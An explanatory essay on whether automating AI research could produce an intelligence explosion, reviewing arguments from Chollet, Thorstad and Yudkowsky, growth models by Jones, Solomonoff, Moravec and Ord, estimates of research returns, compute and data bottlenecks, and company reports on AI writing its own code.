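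Chollet argues more convincingly that intelligence depends on its surroundings. According to a summary reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet regards the brain as one part of a system that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. He thinks our environment, rather than our brains, currently limits our intelligence, and that most human intelligence lies in our civilisation. A superior brain in the same surroundings might therefore achieve little more than ours do.

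This is a good reason to doubt that a program could become superintelligent by rewriting itself in isolation. It is a weaker objection to automated research at an AI company, where the systems have learned from much of what people have written and can run experiments, though they would still have to wait for the results.

Chollet also denied that general intelligence exists, because no problem-solving method beats all others on every possible problem. A commenter in the forum discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* replied that a superintelligent machine only has to outperform people in this universe, and that it could be helpless in a completely random one, as people would be.

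Chollet's strongest evidence is science, which already improves itself. Discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which lead to more discoveries. Yet he argued that exponentially growing effort has produced only linear progress.

Yudkowsky had already accepted much of this. He found it "extremely questionable" whether the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, and suspected that in many fields exponentially more investment produced about the same progress each year. The two men disagree about the cause. Yudkowsky blames how people organise science, which he thinks reduces the average researcher's contribution about as fast as new researchers arrive. Science has added more people without being able to make any of them much cleverer. He also thinks groups use their members' intelligence badly, and mentions Garry Kasparov's win in a chess match against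 "The World". If he is right, cleverer researchers could speed up progress even though adding more researchers did not, but AIs doing research will face the same slowdown if the problems themselves are getting harder.

All but two of the people whom Field and colleagues interviewed were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automating AI research, although the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. These interviews are a poor guide to opinion in the field, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviewers had chosen some of them for their work on self-improvement.

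### Objections to a very large acceleration

Thorstad argues only against the idea that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. He also accepts that intelligence and design ability may have grown in proportion at some points in the history of AI, but doubts that they would keep doing so through many rounds of self-improvement.

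His central reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Chip companies needed about eighteen times as much research to keep up with Moore's law in 2014 as in 1971.

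Thorstad uses the chip figures against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defended the idea of an intelligence explosion in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom supposed that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of computer systems every eighteen months, which would mean that the systems became easier to improve as they got better. But the effort was not constant, so the history of chips does not support this part of his case.

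The same history can also support Yudkowsky's argument. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while research effort grew only eighteen-fold. If the chip designers had been programs running on those chips, their number could have grown far faster than the difficulty of the work. This comparison overstates Yudkowsky's case, because chip research also needs factories and experiments, and a million extra researchers would get in each other's way. But it shows why falling research productivity doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* cites a similar argument from Erdil and Besiroglu, that growth can still be self-reinforcing if the returns to research diminish slowly enough.

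Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in performance, citing research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The gains in chess and Go look linear only because Elo ratings are logarithmic, but this objection doesn't apply to weather prediction.

An AI could also make progress by designing better algorithms, so it would not be relying on hardware alone. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, with the later program Deep Rybka 3, which was rated about 500 points higher on roughly a fifth of the computing power. The comparison is flawed because the figure for Deep Blue's computing power seems to leave out its special-purpose chess chips, but the point about algorithms is sound.

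Thorstad's case rests partly on the burden of proof. Rapid growth usually ends, so he thinks anyone who predicts that it will continue across many orders of magnitude needs very strong evidence. He mentions a 1960 model that fitted human population growth and projected an infinite population by 2026, when the actual population is a little over eight billion.

Even if Thorstad is right, there could still be an intelligence explosion in the milder sense that Chan and colleagues use. To illustrate a bottleneck, he imagines an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the processes can become faster and the rest can't, so the whole can become at most ten times as fast. AI research with a bottleneck like that could still fit ten years of progress into one.

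A ceiling on intelligence would be a different kind of limit. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), a mind that reaches human level can think about anything thinkable, so nothing more intelligent exists. Some tasks certainly have a low ceiling. An adult who never loses at noughts and crosses plays it as well as any superintelligence could.

Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence just recently, with humans. Yudkowsky adds that human brains have plenty of room for improvement, since most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Signals in the brain also travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light.

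Machines could think much faster than we do even if they were no more intelligent. Yudkowsky estimates that it is physically possible to think at least a million times as fast as a human brain does, the same speed-up Vinge imagined for his prisoner. AIs doing research at that speed would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

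## How fast could a self-improvement loop grow?

If AI took over all AI research and nothing else held it back, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. That estimate comes from Chan and colleagues, who put favourable numbers into a short equation. In the same equation, progress becomes infinitely fast about two months later. That almost certainly wouldn't happen, because real AI systems improve in steps that take time, but much of the acceleration before that point could still occur.

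### Three kinds of growth

Let *A* stand for the quality of AI software, such as how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. In the simplest model of a self-improvement loop, the speed at which *A* grows depends only on how large *A* already is:

dA/dt = kA<sup>p</sup>

The left side is the amount *A* gains per unit of time, and *k* is a constant. The growth exponent *p* determines how much past progress helps with further progress. When *A* doubles, the gain per year becomes 2<sup>p</sup> times as large, so the percentage growth rate becomes 2<sup>p−1</sup> times as large. There are three cases:

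- If *p* is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as *A* rises. Progress never quite stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues call this "fizzling out".
- If *p* is exactly 1, the growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time.
- If *p* is above 1, every doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, and *A* reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord calls any growth that does this singular.

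Suppose that *A* starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate of 1 per year in all three cases:

| Years | p = ½ | p = 1 | p = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

An exponent of 2 is extreme, but a much smaller one also leads to infinity in a finite time. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked through cases just above 1 in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). With the same starting point as in the table, growth reaches infinity after ten years with an exponent of 1.1 and after a hundred years with 1.01. The time needed keeps increasing as *p* approaches 1, and at *p* = 1 growth no longer reaches infinity at any finite date.

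### Where the exponent comes from

Recent models of AI progress borrow an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

Here *L* is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is the return on research labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves *A* by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of *A*.

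If the number of researchers stays fixed, the exponent on *A* is 1 − β. That is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so the growth rate of *A* falls toward zero unless the workforce keeps growing.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. If *C* is the available computing power and *A* is how efficiently the AI uses it, the amount of AI labour is *L* = *CA*. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

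dA/dt = δ(CA)<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup> = δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

With computing power held fixed, δC<sup>λ</sup> is a constant, and this equation has the same form as the first, with *p* = 1 + λ − β. Better software now makes further improvements harder to find but also supplies more researchers to look for them. Growth accelerates if λ > β, because *p* is then above 1. Dividing by β gives the equivalent condition *r* = λ/β > 1, where *r* is the returns to research effort.

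Papers use *r* for both quantities. Chan and colleagues use it for λ/β, while Ord uses it for the exponent that is called *p* here. One exceeds 1 exactly when the other does, but their values otherwise differ. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, then *r* is 2 but *p* is 1.25. Someone who mistook that *r* for the exponent would expect each doubling to take half as long as the last, when it would take 84% as long.

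*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses *r*\* for its version of the ratio *r*. In that paper, each extra percent of cumulative research raises the growth rate by *r*\* − 1 percent.

Ord points out that this derivation doesn't really describe an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers become cheaper to run and therefore more numerous, but not more intelligent. He considers the result something of a lower bound, because the AI could also use its research to become more intelligent. Chan and colleagues get the same equation for software that makes AI more capable instead of cheaper, but only by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to *A*. They call this assumption potentially questionable. It could even understate the effect of greater capability, since a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius.

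### Ten times the pace in 17 months

For their worked example, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of very uncertain estimates for three areas of AI research. That makes *p* equal to 1.39. It also makes *r* equal to 1.39, but only because β happens to be so close to 1. The rest of the calculation goes as follows:

1. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes about 76% as long.
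2. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, *A* has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, which is about 8.5. Chan and colleagues round this up to 9.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the time in which software improvements currently double the efficiency of training.
4. Nine doublings then take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76<sup>9</sup>)/(1 − 0.76) months, or about 17.

Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The software would be more than 350 times as efficient as at the start, and the latest doubling would have taken about two weeks. The infinitely many remaining doublings would together take less than two more months.

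*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), which adds randomness to this model, gives a formula for the time until the infinite date equivalent to 1/((λ − β)*g*), where *g* is the initial growth rate. In the example, *g* is about 13.5% per month, so the time is 1/(0.39 × 0.135), or about 19 months. Halving the gap between λ and β with the same *g* would double the wait.

The speed therefore doesn't depend on *r* alone. If λ were 0.70 and β were 0.505, *r* would still be 1.39, but progress would take about 32 months to become ten times as fast. The example's λ is also oddly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, whereas Jones's model normally limits λ to 1 because researchers get in each other's way. Chan and colleagues list this problem among the frictions that could slow AI research. With λ at 1 and β unchanged, progress would slow down very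 slightly instead of accelerating.

The example assumes that AI does all the research from the first day and that λ and β stay constant while *A* grows several hundredfold. It also assumes that no shortage of data or computing power for experiments slows progress. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because AI will reach computational and physical limits, but they don't know how much progress is possible before then.

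The estimate may be too slow because it assumes that the first doubling takes as long as a doubling does today, which leaves out any jump when AI replaces the human workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than current systems. Leading AI companies employ only thousands. Even if most of the extra labor were wasted, the first doubling might take much less than 4.5 months.

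### Computers that design computers

People had found infinities of this kind in models of computer hardware decades earlier. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years through the work of human computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, he reasoned, it would halve every two years. Cheaper computing would then buy more artificial scientists, who would make computing cheaper still. He wrote this as two equations:

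dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

Here *c* is the size of the research community (1 at the start), *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys, *R* is the rate of spending, and *a* is a constant that gives the four-year halving when *c* is 1. In the first equation, spending adds researchers, and in the second, researchers increase the computing power that a dollar buys.

In Solomonoff's model, the community becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive budget. This takes less than five years if the yearly budget could buy a second community at the starting price. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21, so cutting spending by 99% makes it take less than five times as long. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, and he claimed only that the community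 would be at least 100 times as large after 11 years.

Moravec examined how much the prediction of infinite growth depends on assuming that knowledge improves computers so strongly (Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*). In his first model, every new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by the same factor. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, but if computers do the research themselves, the model produces a singularity. Under a weaker assumption, that total computing power is proportional to knowledge, growth is only exponential even when computers do the research. The model again produces a singularity if computing power is proportional to the square of knowledge, which could happen if twice the knowledge made computers both twice as fast and twice as numerous.

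### Why a loop needs ever shorter turns

Ord reduces Solomonoff's idea to a series. Suppose the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The artificial researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Each generation in this series brings the same improvement, a doubling, and the growth becomes infinite because the generations arrive faster and faster. Ord argues that most models have neglected what he calls the generation time, the time one turn of the loop takes. In an equation like dA/dt = kA<sup>p</sup>, every tiny gain immediately helps produce the next, but a real AI system has to be built before it can help build its successor.

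In the first table, *A* reached infinity after one year when *p* = 2. If improvements instead arrive only once a year, and each increases *A* by *A*², then *A* starts at 1 and reaches 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 at the end of the first five years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but *A* is finite on every date because only a finite number of improvements have occurred by then, and each has added a finite amount.

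Ord turns this into a theorem. Growth in steps is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many turns fit into a finite time.
- The improvements add up to an infinite total, so that *A* eventually passes every level.

Both conditions are necessary, and it isn't enough for the generation time to shrink towards zero. If the first turn takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, then about 12,000 turns fit into ten years. But infinitely many turns would take forever, so there would be no singularity even if every turn multiplied *A* by 2<sup>A</sup>.

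If the *n*th turn takes 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> years instead of 1/n, and adds only 1/n to *A*, then all the turns together take a little over 100 years, while the improvements still add up to infinity. This loop is therefore singular, although the other grows enormously faster at first.

Solomonoff's series shows what happens if the generation time stops shrinking. In the table below, every turn doubles *A*. Each turn takes two years in the second column and half as long as the previous turn in the third. In the last column, turns halve in length until they reach three months, then stay that long.

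| Years | Always two years | Halving without limit | Halving down to three months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | 4 | – | 512 |
| 6 | 8 | – | 8,192 |

If each generation takes some minimum time, growth never becomes infinite, but most of the acceleration still happens. Once generations shorten to a minimum of three months, growth continues exponentially, with four doublings a year instead of one every two years.

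Chan and colleagues' example has the same problem. Each doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months, but they report that a single training run can now take three months or more. If new models could join the research only once every three months and nothing else changed, progress would take a little over two years, instead of 17 months, to become ten times as fast, and it would never become infinitely fast. They mention ways to avoid some of the waiting, such as improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, but say it is unclear how much these could help.

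Doubling times can hide this problem. In the series that ran from 1 to 3,263,442, *A* doubled almost eleven times during the fifth year, or about once a month, even though each turn of the loop still took a year. A doubling time can shrink towards zero because each improvement is larger than the last, but that alone never produces a singularity.

Generation times also vary widely between loops. According to Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, software has the shortest delays, because developers only need to train new models, and chip production has the longest, because it requires new factories. Ord's examples range from decades, for a new way of printing chips, to seconds, for an AI rewriting the software that connects it to its tools. But he expects the very fast loops to run out of improvements soon, because each changes only a small part of what makes an AI good at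 research.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Growth can overtake every exponential curve without reaching infinity at any date. The standard equation hides this possibility, since any *p* above 1 gives a singularity. A slightly different equation doesn't:

dA/dt = A log(A)

Ord gives an example in which the number of AI researchers, *A*, might grow as an exponential of an exponential. Each researcher contributes slightly more when there are more colleagues to learn from, in proportion to the logarithm of their number. The percentage growth rate then rises forever, but *A* is finite at any given time.

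Kurzweil, the writer who did most to popularise the singularity, preferred this equation in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec. He thought growth of this kind was already visible in long-run data. He also found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge, so he did not expect a singularity in the mathematical sense.

In models without steps, growth is faster than exponential but not singular only under a very narrow range of conditions. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm was enough to make growth reach infinity in a finite time again. Ord's main result is that this range is much wider when the loop runs in steps. It then includes every case where the improvements grow faster than in proportion to *A* and the generation time can't fall to zero. Ord considers this the default, which seems right for any loop that includes training or experiments.

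### Where the growth would level off

Ord describes one plausible course for an intelligence explosion. At first, human researchers produce exponential growth at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises, so progress is faster than exponential. When the generation time reaches its minimum, progress becomes exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, *A* levels off as it nears a ceiling.

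The usual equation for that flattening adds a second term to exponential growth:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

While *A* is small compared with the ceiling *K*, the second term hardly matters. As *A* approaches *K*, the two terms cancel and growth stops.

The ceiling on an intelligence explosion could be lower than the highest intelligence that is physically possible. Even the best neural networks and silicon chips might fall far short of the best possible programs and computers. Training data might also lack information that some skills need, such as knowledge that people never write down. An explosion could stall before reaching its ceiling because of some limitation in the AI that started it, so two explosions might end at different levels.

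Part of the software could also reach its limit long before the whole does. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If these are 50% efficient now, AI can make them at most twice as efficient, however clever it becomes. An AI that mainly helped with such programs would cause what they call a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows again.

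### Why a finite run of data can't settle it

A measure of AI can grow at a rising rate every month without its growth being singular. If it grew by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third, and the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, it would increase about 310-fold in the first year but never become infinite.

The difficulty is mathematical, so more accurate measurements would not remove it. If dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any positive function, *A* takes about dA/f(A) to make a small gain dA. The time to infinity is the sum of all those small times:

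t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the present value of A to infinity

Growth is singular if this integral is finite, which depends on how f behaves at levels no AI has reached. Two functions could fit every measurement so far even though one leads to infinity and the other to a plateau. The choice of scale for *A* matters less, because a quantity and its logarithm reach infinity on the same date.

Growth can also look ordinary until shortly before a singularity. In the version that Moravec considered most realistic, people keep contributing at a steady pace while computers gradually overtake them. Suppose human work alone would double computer speed every two years. Nine years before the date when the model predicts infinite speed, computers would be less than 5% faster than that trend, a difference that real measurements of AI could miss. They would be 55% faster with three years left, and more than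 three times as fast with one year left.

It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and predict explosive growth that doesn't happen. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that over a million years the human population's percentage growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. That corresponds to *p* = 2, which implies an infinite population in a finite time. The 1960 projection of an infinite population in 2026 also fit past growth well, but the pattern did not continue.

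Ord still counts an exponent above 1, measured over some range, as evidence that growth will be singular, and an exponent below 1 as evidence against it. He thinks it would also help to know whether the exponent is rising, how quickly the generation time is falling, and how far it can fall. Outsiders can't measure most of this, so he suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

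## Is AI already speeding up its own development, and what could stop the loop?

AI is already speeding up its own development, but probably not by enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. AI companies report that models write most of their code and do a growing share of their research. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the feedback is a little over half as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself, and is getting stronger. The most serious obstacle is probably the supply of computing power for experiments, but only the companies have the data to show how serious it is.

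### How much of the research AI does now

Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures quantity, not quality.

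In March, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company suspects the true figure was somewhat lower, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is more sceptical. People can misjudge how much a tool helps them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a trial in early 2025 which found that AI made experienced programmers less productive, although the models have improved a great deal since then.

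Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work with only high-level human supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, that share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so this number is also hard for outsiders to check.

OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. But *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that people had to intervene in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

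AI does best when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

In a more open-ended test, two human researchers and a team of Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Without good supervision, the strong model does worse than it would if it learned from correct answers. The researchers closed roughly 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it, and the result did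 not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

There is less evidence that AI can choose what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the person or the model had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the 64% score does not mean that Claude has better judgment than its researchers. The increase is more informative, but it also relies on Claude's judgments of which idea was better.

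*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) is a rare independent test of that question. It gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended in much the same way. Two cases can't establish how often research by AI agents fails, but they are consistent with Anthropic's own account that Claude is very good at carrying out experiments and much weaker at choosing goals.

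*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The companies have a commercial interest in looking advanced, but they also have reasons to play down their speed, since they would attract more regulation if they seemed close to losing control of the process.

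### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Even if AI did all the research, progress would slow if each improvement made the next one much harder to find. Progress accelerates only while the returns to research effort, *r*, are above 1, meaning that doubling the effort eventually more than doubles the efficiency of AI software.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued from early estimates that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The most careful estimates since then are in Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They estimated *r* separately for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by comparing the rate of software improvement with the growth in the number of published papers. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9.

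The estimates are highly uncertain. Chan and colleagues give 90% intervals, which should contain the true value with 90% probability if the model is right. The interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. The other two intervals extend down to 0.73 and 0.38, low enough for progress to fade.

Published papers are a crude measure of effort. Much of the work that improves language models never becomes a paper about language, because companies keep it secret or because the idea came from another field. Residual connections, a part of nearly every large language model, came largely from research on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, based on what OpenAI spent between 2022 and 2025. In that period its computing budget grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model software became about three times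 as efficient each year. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending:

r = growth of software efficiency / growth of research effort = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The growth rates are natural logarithms, so 1.1 means a tripling. This estimate of *r* is just below the threshold, whereas the first method put language models clearly above it. The estimate could be too low, because OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, whose research effort has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's. Counting that effort would lower the denominator and raise *r*.

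The historical record doesn't settle whether diminishing returns would stop an intelligence explosion, and any claim that *r* is definitely above 1 relies on a count of papers.

### Is there enough computing power for experiments?

A million AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, and testing AI software takes a lot of computing power. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on the final training runs of its models and the rest on experiments and other work that did not go directly into a product.

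To show how much this could matter, Ho and Whitfill suppose that computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort and AI labour for one-third. Doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips would then multiply research effort by only 2<sup>1/3</sup>, an increase of 26%. The value of *r* that matters for a software-only explosion would be a third of the original estimate. Their estimates, which ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, would fall to between 0.4 and 0.63, all below 1.

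The same correction turns the speedup into a slowdown in the example where AI progress becomes ten times as fast within 17 months. With two-thirds of the weight on a fixed supply of computing power, each doubling of software efficiency takes 46% longer than the last, instead of 24% less time.

Progress could still speed up sharply at the start. If a company went from thousands of human researchers to millions of AI ones, its research labour would grow about a thousandfold. Research effort would then grow tenfold, the cube root of a thousand, even with no new chips. Progress would later slow, but the company might already have made several years' worth.

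All of this assumes that AI labour can keep replacing computing power at the same rate however scarce computing power becomes. If the two are harder to substitute, the speed of research has a fixed upper limit. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* models this case with a standard economic formula, in which the number ρ sets how easily one input can replace another. With ρ at −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

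The ceiling depends heavily on ρ and on the starting weights of labour and computing power. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, it is 2<sup>1/0.2</sup>, or 32. It falls to 4 if ρ is −0.5, and to 2 if ρ is −1. If ρ stays at −0.2 but computing power has two-thirds of the weight, the ceiling is about 8. A 30-fold speed-up would fit a year's progress into 12 days, so a bottleneck with a ceiling that high would still allow an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues use the term, while a ceiling of 2 would not.

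Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily companies substitute between researchers and computing power, using changes in their relative price. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

The main uncertainty is whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If researchers can learn from tests of a fixed size, better software lets them run more tests on the same chips. If the tests have to grow, better software doesn't help, because it also makes the largest models bigger. Chan and colleagues conclude from Whitfill and Wu's work that a software-only explosion is impossible in that case. Companies already predict some behaviour of large models from small ones, and AI researchers might find better ways to do so.

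A company could also overcome the shortage by buying more chips with the extra revenue that better AI brings in. Cunningham and colleagues include this larger loop in their model and expect it to be slower than the software loop. A lack of electricity or capital could limit it, as could an economy too small to pay for more.

### Why the estimates of r may be wrong

Ho and Whitfill studied a period when computing power grew very fast, which could have made software research look more productive than it was. Some improvements help much more at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power but fairly small gains when they use little. If computing power had stayed the same, researchers might have invented the transformer without getting much benefit from it.

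Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to make this precise. Let *T* be the computing power used for training, *A* the quality of the software, and *C* the capability of the resulting model:

C = min(A, T) × T

In this model, better software (*A*) helps only until it reaches the level of computing power (*T*). If both have grown together, so that *A* = *T*, capability is *T*². An analyst who divides capability by computing power gets *T* and concludes that software has improved as fast as the chips. But if the supply of chips stops growing, a better algorithm adds nothing. Real AI research is less extreme, but one cited study found that efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales and only 1.5-fold at small ones.

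Other errors may have made *r* look too small. Most estimates cover only a model's main training stage and leave out later training and better tools. Greater intelligence could raise *r* further, but Ho and Whitfill note that nobody knows whether an AI twice as smart is worth two researchers or many more. But *r* might be lower if research improved intelligence instead of efficiency, because intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly.

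Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data. They propose randomly assigning different computing budgets to teams and comparing how many useful innovations each team makes. They also want to test whether improvements found in small models carry over to large ones. These experiments would be expensive, and only a few companies could run the largest ones, but they would address the weakest part of the argument for an intelligence explosion.

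### Data, human judgment and waiting

AI development also depends on training data. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of internet data will probably grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Developers have partly overcome this limit in mathematics and programming by using reinforcement learning, which also suits much of AI research. In biology, training may have to wait for a laboratory to test the model's answers.

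Researchers disagree about how much of past AI progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of it did. Some of those gains, such as those from filtering bad text out of the training data, can probably happen only once. Others might continue, because AI could help design new practice problems for its successors. A shortage of data might also hold back only some abilities. AI could then get rapidly better at optimising AI software while its other abilities, and its effect on the economy, grew at an ordinary pace.

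Human work is already a bottleneck in places. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now writes code faster than people at Anthropic can review it. The company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. The same law explains Thorstad's example, in which a bottleneck limits an algorithm to a tenfold speed-up.

The limit rises as AI takes over more tasks. If the human share fell from 20% to 10% and then to 5%, the maximum speed-up would rise from 5-fold to 10-fold and then to 20-fold. Davidson and colleagues, in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), studied this kind of race between automation and bottlenecks in a model that includes both software and hardware. As Chan and colleagues describe the result, sufficiently fast automation of both could produce infinite growth in finite time despite the bottlenecks.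 The result is theoretical, and nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation or for how long.

Of the things that could stop the loop, research judgment is the most likely. Field and colleagues found that 15 of the 25 AI researchers they interviewed distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought instead that AI could easily produce many ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. In November 2026, METR's staff found no useful designs among the evaluations that AI models had proposed, which is consistent with either view.

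Anthropic answers this objection by arguing that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks, and fixing it. In its view, AI is already good at that kind of work, so it could speed up research a great deal without ever having a brilliant idea. This seems right about the speed of ordinary progress, but it gives less support to the idea of an intelligence explosion, because researchers may run out of things to fix in a single design.

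Some steps take time no matter how many people work on them. A thousand extra researchers can't make a long training run finish sooner unless they find a more efficient method. Ho and Whitfill also argue that some discoveries have to come in sequence because each depends on the last. The standard model of research leaves this out, so in that model an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress at once. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much such delays would slow an intelligence explosion.

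### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these problems by asking a narrower question. How much more productive does AI research become when AI models get slightly better? They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one score, as Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Their calculation has three steps:

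1. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. A given percentage increase in effort therefore goes with the same percentage increase in efficiency.
2. Making the software 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. (The number 2.7 is *e*, the base of natural logarithms.)
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points have to make research at least 2.7 times as productive. That works out at 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

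Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. If Anthropic's research became 15% more productive when its staff switched from 4.7 to 4.8, the company would be at the threshold.

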